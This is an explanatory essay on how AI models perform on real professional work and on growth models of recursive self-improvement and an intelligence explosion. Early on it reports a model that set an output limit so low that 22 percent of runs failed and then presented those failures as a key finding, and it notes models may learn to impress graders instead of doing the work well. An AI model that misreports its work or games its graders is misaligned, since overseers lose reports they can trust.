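Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and analysing data (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In the first round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks. The models had to find the relevant background and use software tools, as an employee would. Staff then graded the results against a rubric of the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

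Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of 65 percent. Staff would have rejected or revised the output on every task. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming, than at work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphics, produced a chart with too much information to be clear.

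*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, describes the second round, which again tested six models. Again, none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make it hard for them to correct their mistakes.

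A model can average 82 percent and still produce almost nothing that is ready to use. Suppose a piece of work has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65 percent it meets all ten about 1 percent of the time, at 82 percent about 14 percent of the time, and at 98 percent about 82 percent of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the pattern helps to explain why businesses may notice little for a long time and then hand a task over to models quite suddenly. Epoch has already handed over simple charts, and it dropped them from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Removing solved tasks also makes the models' progress look slower than it is.

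The test is small and reflects one employer's standards, which are far above the median person's abilities. The median person could not plan an AI research project either, so the results do not show that these models fall short of AGI under the median-person definition. They are more relevant to whether AI can do research without supervision.

AI agents score lower on larger collections of professional work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard a client would accept. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent, Claude Fable 5, met this standard on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the benchmark first appeared.

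*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 difficult tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and AI research itself. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4 percent, although safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some tasks. These scores are hard to place within the human range, since a good lawyer would presumably score close to zero on the chip design tasks.

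Strengths also differ between models that are about equally good overall. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on one scale, and Lee calculated separate versions for mathematics and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Models with similar overall scores can differ by more than this. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the overall index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work.

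In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes about the use of AI at work, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but well behind people on important parts of many of those tasks. He calls this "Jagged AGI". He finds that the gaps have become harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

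### Why tasks with checkable answers advance first

A computer can check a formal proof or test a program within seconds, but no comparable check exists for a research plan. This difference matters most in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. If an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent and an expert charges $100 to review a plan, $1 million pays for a billion graded answers but only 10,000 graded plans. Experts also disagree with each other, and a model may learn to impress them instead of doing the work well.

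Checkable answers also help after training, because making many attempts is useful only if someone can pick out the good ones, and a model that prefers its own output to better work is a poor judge. Developers can also easily measure which changes to their models improve performance on checkable tasks. Forecasting falls between checkable and uncheckable tasks, because the right answer becomes clear only after a delay.

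This is also a reason to be careful with the table of crossing times. Historians of AI can date a crossing only where performance can be scored, so the known cases come mainly from the fields in which machines improve most easily. Chess, draughts, Go and StarCraft all have a winner, and every picture in ImageNet has a label. Nobody has a comparable record for management or teaching. But a clear score was not enough for quick progress in chess. Early programs ran on slow computers and, unlike later ones, did not learn from millions of games.

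AI systems are also improving at work that is hard to check. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold, and the best average on Epoch's tasks went from 65 to 82 percent between the two rounds. Researchers disagree about whether progress on such work will keep up with progress on tasks that are easy to check. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task.

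### Narrow and broad capabilities

If AI research is mostly checkable work, it could accelerate while AI's performance on most other work does not. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this possibility mathematically in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They distinguish narrow capability, *C*₁, which an AI needs to improve algorithms, from broad capability, *C*₂, which it needs for economically valuable work in general. Better algorithms raise both, but only *C*₁ helps improve them further.

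Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *Ȧ* the amount by which it improves in a given period. Write ε(*Y*, *X*) for the elasticity of *Y* with respect to *X*, meaning the percentage change in *Y* when *X* rises by 1 percent. With the number of human researchers and the supply of compute held fixed, progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if:

ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*₁) × ε(*C*₁, *A*) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on further progress, such as when earlier discoveries have used up the easy ideas. The second is the effect through AI, which is the gain in narrow capability from better algorithms multiplied by the gain in research from narrow capability. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is *Ȧ* divided by *A*, so it increases if *A* rises by 1 percent and *Ȧ* rises by more than 1 percent.

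This condition does not include broad capability. An AI company's algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while its models got better at law or graphic design at the same rate as before or at a falling rate. Chalmers had allowed for this by making his argument depend on a link between the ability that improves itself and the abilities people care about. Cunningham and colleagues make this link measurable.

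For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition needs another term:

ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*₁) × ε(*C*₁, *A*) + d log ε(*C*₂, *A*) / d log *A* > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call the new term a superelasticity. The growth rate of broad capability equals the growth rate of *A* multiplied by ε(*C*₂, *A*), which measures how much of each gain in algorithms passes through to general work. The superelasticity is the percentage change in this pass-through when *A* rises by 1 percent. If the pass-through is constant, the superelasticity is zero and both kinds of capability accelerate together. It is negative if each further gain in algorithms does less for general work than the last.

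Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.12 and the superelasticity is −0.3. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 9 percent, so AI research is accelerating. But the pass-through falls by about 19 percent, so the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 12 percent. Models would keep getting better at general work, but more and more slowly, while their makers reported record progress in algorithms.

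Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if extra computing power is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while a lack of data holds it back on other tasks. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Cunningham and colleagues admit that dividing tasks so cleanly is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would more plausibly cover everything that is easy to check, including many parts of mathematics and most programming. It would therefore still affect the economy, though very unevenly.

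The division may also put too much of AI research on the narrow side. Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new model architectures. In Epoch's tests, AI was weak at the parts of research that are hard to check, such as turning a promising idea into a workable experiment. If progress in algorithms depends heavily on those parts, the loop requires broad capability too, and an acceleration driven only by narrow abilities would soon stall until general abilities caught up.

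Spillover from checkable to uncheckable work could close the gap, but a single jump in broad capability would not be enough, because the pass-through could keep shrinking afterwards. In the example, the superelasticity would have to rise from −0.3 to above −0.12. Habits that a model learns from proofs and programs, such as looking for its own errors, might carry over to planning and writing more fully with each generation. Automated researchers might also find ways to learn from far fewer examples, or build graders that judge a research plan as reliably as a computer now checks a proof. Such graders would make uncheckable work checkable, so other fields could benefit from a billion attempts, as mathematics did.

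## How does one generation of AI improve the next?

Making a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, involves seven broad steps: coming up with ideas, writing code, running small experiments, preparing data, doing the main training run, tuning the model and testing it. Today's AI systems can contribute to all seven, but much more to some than to others.

### From an idea to a finished model

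A researcher starts with an idea, such as a new way for a model to keep track of a long text. An AI can suggest such ideas and search the literature to see whether anyone has tried them. The researcher then needs code to test the idea, and AI already writes most of it. Testing every idea at full size would cost too much, so researchers train small models with and without the change and estimate from the results whether it would help a large one. An AI can set up these experiments, fix the errors and adjust the settings. A more capable one could also reduce the number of experiments needed by predicting which ideas will fail.

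Other staff prepare the data by collecting text, removing duplicates and filtering out poor material. An AI can help with the filtering or write new examples. In the main training run, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across the whole collection. This can occupy thousands of chips for months. An AI can do little during the run except watch for faults, but beforehand it can write faster low-level programs for the chips to shorten the run.

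Developers then tune the resulting model into a useful system by training it on examples of good answers and then having it practise tasks with reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these later stages have started to use as much computing power as the main training run, or more. AI can write many of the practice tasks and grade many of the answers, so this shift gives it a larger role. Finally, staff test the model's abilities and look for dangerous behaviour. An AI can write test questions and read the transcripts, although people have good reason to double-check a system that helps to judge its own successor.

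Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reviewed the evidence on these steps and concluded that "AI research will be end-to-end automated" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*). According to tomwong001's notes on the essay, in *Recursive self-improvement*, Clark relied on many separate results, including tests of software engineering, tuning models and writing faster low-level programs. Good results on separate steps are weaker evidence than a completed research project, because whoever designs a test has already chosen the problem and defined success.

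### Better code and designs

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI can improve its successors: better code and designs, better data, and specialisation. They compare these to genetic evolution, culture and the division of labour in humans. Human genes change slowly, so culture and the division of labour account for most of the recent growth in what people can do. AI developers can rewrite a system's code in an afternoon, so better code and designs could matter much more for AI progress than genetic change has for recent human progress.

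AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, is an example of how one generation of AI can improve the next. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices and improvements to the circuits of production chips. Most of the computing time in neural networks goes to multiplying matrices, so such discoveries can make the next model cheaper to train. People still choose the problem and write the evaluator that scores each program.

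A single discovery of this kind usually has a small effect. If one operation takes up 20 percent of a training run, and an AI finds a program that does it in three quarters of the time, the whole run becomes 5 percent shorter. The company can use the saved computing power to train a slightly better model, which may find further savings.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes a system called the AI Scientist, which automates more of the research process. It builds a list of ideas in a given area of machine learning and discards any too similar to existing work. It then writes code and runs experiments in four stages: getting a basic version working, adjusting the settings, running the main experiments, and testing how much each component contributes. At each stage it tries several variants in parallel, repairs some of those that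 fail and carries the best one forward. Finally, it writes a paper from its notes, and a separate AI reviewer scores it.

The team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical human papers. The team judged that none of its three papers met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32 percent.

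People gave the system the workshop's theme, picked out the most promising results at each stage and chose the three papers. They checked that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, but did not edit anything. Lu and colleagues point out that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would still have produced those papers, along with others. But recognising good work is an important part of research, and the AI reviewer was much more lenient than people. It accepted 52 percent of the papers from 2025 that the conference had rejected, while human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference wrongly accepted 17 percent. The AI reviewer also rejected fewer good papers, so its balanced accuracy was about the same as the human reviewers', at 66 percent.

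The system also produced naive ideas, faulty code and inaccurate citations. But it ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and the AI reviewer's scores rose with newer models and with more computing power per paper. A current version would probably do better.

The AI Scientist did not improve the models it ran on, which came from other companies. It is therefore evidence that AI can carry a project from idea to paper, but not that such papers lead to better AI. Jeff Clune, one of its developers, hopes that communities of such agents will build on their own earlier discoveries, according to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026). (UBC is the University of British Columbia.)

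### Better data from running the model

A model can also improve its successor by producing better training data. The clearest example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. At first these estimates are practically random. AlphaZero then repeats a cycle:

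1. A search program uses the network's estimates to look ahead along the most promising lines of play, and chooses a move.
2. AlphaZero plays complete games against itself in this way.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its first impression of a position comes closer to the search's choice of move and to the actual result of the game.
4. The improved network guides the next round of search, which then finds better moves with the same amount of computing power.

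The search makes the system play better than the network could alone, and training then teaches the network to match that better play. Each version learns to choose, without searching, moves that the previous one needed the search to find. DeepMind's researchers supplied the rules, the search program and the training method, none of which changed during training.

Language models can learn in a similar way. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20 percent of the time. If it makes 16 independent attempts, at least one is correct about 97 percent of the time. Training on the correct attempts can then make the next version more likely to succeed on its first try. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, describes several such methods. One, STaR, has a model write out its reasoning, then trains it on the results that pass a filter.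 Another, Absolute Zero, has the model invent its own practice problems and checks the answers by running code.

The filtering is essential. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models stop improving, or get worse, when trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output. The method therefore needs reliable feedback, which the rules of Go provide automatically.

### Division of labour, and improving the improver

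The third mechanism is specialisation. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had had to spend his days farming, even with every earlier physics book available. If specialisation lets 80 agents do work that used to take 100, the other 20 can take on new work, perhaps in specialities the group previously had no agents to spare for. By contrast, simply adding agents to a team does not free any resources for the next round. Specialisation has the least evidence of the three mechanisms, as it is often superficial among today's agents.

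All three mechanisms can produce a better AI without producing one that is better at improving AI. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as:

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ; *Φ*ₖ)

Here *X* is whatever is being improved, *Φ* is the feedback, and *I* is the improver, which proposes, tests and selects changes. The subscript *k* numbers the versions. In AlphaZero, *X* became far better at Go while *I* stayed as its designers had written it. AlphaZero therefore improved itself, but not recursively in the strict sense.

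A language model at an AI company is the *X* that researchers are trying to improve. Once it starts writing their code and running their experiments, it also becomes part of the next *I*. The argument from successive generations requires *I* to improve as well as *X*, but a new model might be much better at law and chemistry without having better research ideas.

### Three loops at different speeds

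AI can improve software, chip design, or chip production. Each forms a feedback loop, because better software and more computing power both help make better AI. The times in the table are rough and assume methods similar to today's.

| Loop | What AI improves | What must happen before the next generation benefits | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data, and the tools and instructions around a model | Tests and, for larger changes, a new training run | Hours to months |
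| Chip design | The chips' circuits and layout | Factories make the new chips and data centres install them | One to three years |
| Chip production | Factories and the machines in them | Builders put up and equip new factories | Several years |

The fastest software changes are to what Liu and colleagues call the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. Developers can change it without retraining the model. A software improvement can also reach every suitable chip at once, whereas a better chip design helps only as new chips are installed. If a new design doubles performance and makes up half of all installed chips after a year, total computing power is only 50 percent higher than if every chip had the old design.

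Software gains also increase the supply of automated researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the compute needed to run a model of a given ability, so the same chips could run twice as many automated researchers.

Genewein and colleagues expect the production loop's dependence on physical work to limit how much AI can speed it up. An intelligence explosion that took only months would therefore have to come mainly from software, using little more than the chips that existed when it began. The slower loops could still matter over several years by supplying more computing power once the easier software gains had run out.

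### Chollet: a better brain is not enough

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. In his view, a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, tools, an upbringing and a culture. Improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while everything else runs at the same pace. He argued that a clever person raised in the jungle would achieve little, and that no individual could build a human-level AI alone, because that takes a whole civilisation. Civilisation has been improving its own tools for thousands of years, but Chollet thought this had produced only roughly linear progress, because each improvement runs into some other bottleneck.

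Yudkowsky responded to the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He agreed that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but saw no reason to think it always needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that played only Go, surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its possible bottlenecks, because people find ways around them. He still expected bottlenecks to have some effect, and suggested that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might be only fifty times faster.

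AlphaGo Zero dealt only with a board and a set of rules, which a computer can simulate very quickly. It is therefore good evidence for Yudkowsky's position only where the environment also runs at computer speed. Much of AI research meets this condition, since code, tests and small training runs all exist on computers, but work such as running a hospital does not.

Agents in AI laboratories can search the web, run programs, keep notes and work with each other, so Chollet's picture of a lone brain describes them poorly. Developers improve these surroundings as well as the model, and Liu and colleagues describe systems in which the agent and its practice environment improve together. Chollet thought that intelligence could only grow through this kind of joint development, and recent progress largely supports him. But joint development can take place inside a data centre in days or weeks, so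 his view does not imply that growth must be slow. His point about bottlenecks holds up better, because faster agents do not speed up a training run that is already using all the available chips.

### Hanson: improvement is spread across an economy

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for a sudden explosion in one AI's abilities.) Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that secretly improves its own tools, uses them to make better tools, and eventually becomes productive enough to take over most industries. He asked why anyone should find this story more plausible when the tools are AI.

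The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

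Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress, which he called "recursivity". He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not, because Engelbart's tools helped people work but left their brains unchanged. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

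Hanson developed the objection in a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that intelligence is the ability to do many mental tasks, and that it depends on thousands of separate components that people have to improve one by one. In his view, a project with a tiny share of the world's resources could not do this faster than everyone else combined. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines one blacksmith building it alone.

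Later evidence supports Hanson's description of how AI improves. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Competition has also kept any one company from pulling far ahead. For example, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly tied. Every company still depends on others for chips and electricity.

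Researchers disagree about how much exceptional talent matters. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen reasons for doubting a local explosion, including that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the best researchers sometimes produce hundreds of times as much as others in the same field. If they are right, a company with slightly better automated researchers could gain a larger lead than Hanson expected.

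Hanson's assumption that a single project must be small is now out of date. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of it AI. Such a workforce could use the company's tools all day, report their faults and test thousands of small improvements. It could do much of what Hanson thought required an outside community of builders and users, although copies of one model would probably share more blind spots than the members of such a community.

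Hanson always objected specifically to the idea that one small project could overtake the rest of the world within weeks. In 2014 he accepted that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks and might greatly speed up economic growth. The argument from successive generations does not require every generation to come from one company, so machines could far surpass people even if no single system ever dominated the industry.

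## When do improvements compound, and when do they fade?

AI systems could keep designing better successors for decades without progress speeding up. Each improvement adds to the effort available for further research but uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next discovery takes more work. Progress accelerates if effort grows faster than difficulty, and fades if difficulty grows faster.

### Early versions of the question

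In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote this relation as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the design work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If it rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as optimisation power, intelligence grows by the same amount each year, and if recalcitrance rises faster, the yearly gains shrink. Bostrom had no way of measuring recalcitrance, but he suspected that it might be low near the human level, partly because a machine that had just learned to read well could then absorb whole libraries.

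Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much a mind gains by using its thinking to improve its thinking. His illustration was the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of *k* new neutrons, so the reaction would grow if *k* was above 1 and die away if it was below 1. When the reactor first sustained a reaction in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a *k* of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time each cycle takes can therefore matter as much as the gain per cycle.

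Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", work on self-improvement brings only logarithmic returns. Suppose a million units of work bring an improvement of 6, the base-10 logarithm of a million. Adding those 6 units to the original million raises the next improvement to just 6.000003. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually moves the world economy to a faster rate of exponential growth. In an "intelligence explosion", a system gets large returns quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

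He argued for the explosion partly from human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is weak evidence about engineering, because engineers and evolution look for improvements in very different ways. He also mentioned that exponentially more computing power had brought chess programs only linear gains in rating, which seems to favour the fizzle. He thought the debate needed explicit curves of returns that historical evidence could contradict.

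### The growth model

Most recent work on the question adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for the whole economy. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured for example by its algorithmic efficiency. Let *E* be effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their productivity. Chan and colleagues then write:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

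The left side is the amount by which software quality rises per unit of time. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41 percent faster, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate:

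growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of researchers and a β of 1, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. A company can keep growth steady only by hiring more people.

Full automation changes this, because better software then supplies the extra researchers. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of automated researchers grows in proportion to *A*, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the previous formula, and writing *c* for *k*^λ, gives:

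growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

The outcome now depends on whether λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is also above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.) When *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate, so the next doubling takes less time. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows but never stops.

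In the model, Bostrom's optimisation power is *E*^λ and his recalcitrance is *A*^(β−1). The model is also a special case of Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, where 1 − β is the direct effect of past progress and λ is the effect through AI.

The most questionable step is *E* = *kA*. The equation is exact if *A* measures how efficiently a finished model runs. But if *A* measures how efficiently developers can train a model of a given ability, better software produces more capable researchers rather than a larger number of them. Chan and colleagues must then assume that effective labour still doubles whenever training efficiency does, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

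### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues worked through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They assumed the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6.

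Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The table compares this case with two others that start at the same pace. In the last column, λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so *r* is 0.8.

| | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
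| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 100% | 115% |
| Time for nine doublings | 17 months | 3 years 4 months | 6 years 3 months |
| Growth rate afterwards compared with the start | 11 times | the same | 0.29 times |

Software quality rises 512-fold in all three cases. Even the fading case is fast compared with most technologies, so someone who believes *r* is below 1 can still expect AI to improve enormously within a decade.

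The ratio *r* decides whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. A λ of 1.40 is implausible because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas Jones's model normally limits λ to 1. With λ = 1 and the same *r*, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

The example may also understate how fast progress would be, because it starts at today's pace. A company that replaced a few thousand researchers with millions of automated ones would get a large one-off increase in research effort before the feedback loop added anything.

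### Why the formula must fail

If the doublings in this example continued forever, their total length would still be finite:

4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

Software quality would therefore reach infinity in the nineteenth month. The twentieth doubling would take less than a day and the thirtieth little more than an hour. This is impossible, so the formula must stop holding before then. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can operate only so fast. They also think *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before that.

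Ord traces the infinity to the model's use of continuous time. In reality, a discovery speeds up research only after someone has built it into a working system. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and so on, the total would still be finite at every date.

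In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider systems that shorten their successors' training time. If every generation could do this without limit, generation times would shrink towards zero and progress would again reach a singularity. Eth and Davidson do not think this could continue indefinitely. In Ord's scenario, AI progress accelerates as machines take over the slow human steps, continues at a high but steady exponential rate once the loop cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off.

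A minimum doubling time makes less difference to the worked example than one might expect. Suppose software quality can never double in less than a month. Progress reaches 4.5 times today's pace and stays there, so the tenfold speed-up never happens. But the first six doublings still take about 15 months and the next three take one month each, so software quality rises 512-fold in about 18 months. The formula is therefore more reliable for predicting how far AI gets in a year and a half than how fast it is improving by then.

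### Ideas getting harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research becomes less productive over time in many fields, including farming, drug development and computer hardware. Doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

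This is compatible with an *r* far above 1, even though it looks like evidence for the fading case. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of output, which makes *r* about 5. For productivity in the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3 when λ is 1, so *r* is about a third. Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but acceleration depends on whether β is below λ.

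Despite the high *r*, chip progress did not accelerate, because a denser chip could not do the work of a chip engineer. The workforce grew only as fast as companies hired, which was just enough to keep progress steady. Full automation of AI research would remove this limit. But Chan and colleagues caution that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. In a loop driven by software alone, only the labour would grow, and the relevant *r* is lower.

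### Estimates of *r* for AI

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for three fields of AI. It measures output with existing estimates of how quickly each field's software had improved, and uses the number of research papers as a stand-in for research effort. It calculates which values of *r* are most plausible given both. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest at 1.89. The table gives the 90 percent credible intervals, the ranges that would contain the true value with 90 percent probability if the model and data were right.

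| Field | 90 percent interval for *r* | Includes values below 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 | No |
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 | Yes |

Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure research effort at OpenAI directly, from late 2022 to 2025. They estimated that staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models rose about threefold a year. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight, because it takes roughly that share of OpenAI's research budget. These figures give an *r* of about 0.96, and holding the compute for experiments fixed would lower it much further.

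Other estimates are just as scattered. Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4. For computer chess, an earlier study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho found 0.83, with an interval of roughly 0.53 to 1.12. The chess estimate deserves some extra weight because chess ratings provide a detailed record of progress, whereas Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for the three fields in the table and had to assume it was constant. The field with the best data thus has a central estimate below 1, which is some evidence against acceleration, though chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

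Some flaws in the data probably make *r* look too high. Computing power grew very quickly during the years studied, so some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers may have come from having more chips. For instance, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have gained much less from it.

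Other flaws work in the opposite direction. AI companies draw on academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than in the companies themselves. Including academic research would lower the measured growth in effort and so raise *r*. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for the finished model. If one brilliant researcher can achieve more than any number of mediocre ones, gains in capability also add more effective labour than *E* = *kA* implies.

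Counting papers can underestimate or overestimate the research behind a technology. Language models depend on "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work that made these models possible. But most computer vision papers contributed nothing to language models, so including them all would count too much.

Finally, the model itself may not apply to an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested it on economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort many times within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the model sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It would predict that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, could make infinite progress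 in five minutes. Overall, these estimates make acceleration after full automation a serious possibility, but they are too weak to show that it is more likely than not.

### Gains that leak away and gains that spread

The condition that *r* exceed 1 assumes that every gain in research ability reaches the next system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) allows for losses. An AI's research idea may fail a review, wait for computing time or never make it into the next model. Burtsev multiplies the strength of the feedback by χ (chi), the fraction that gets through, and divides by the rate at which research gets harder. The result works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, an improvement leads to further improvement larger than itself.

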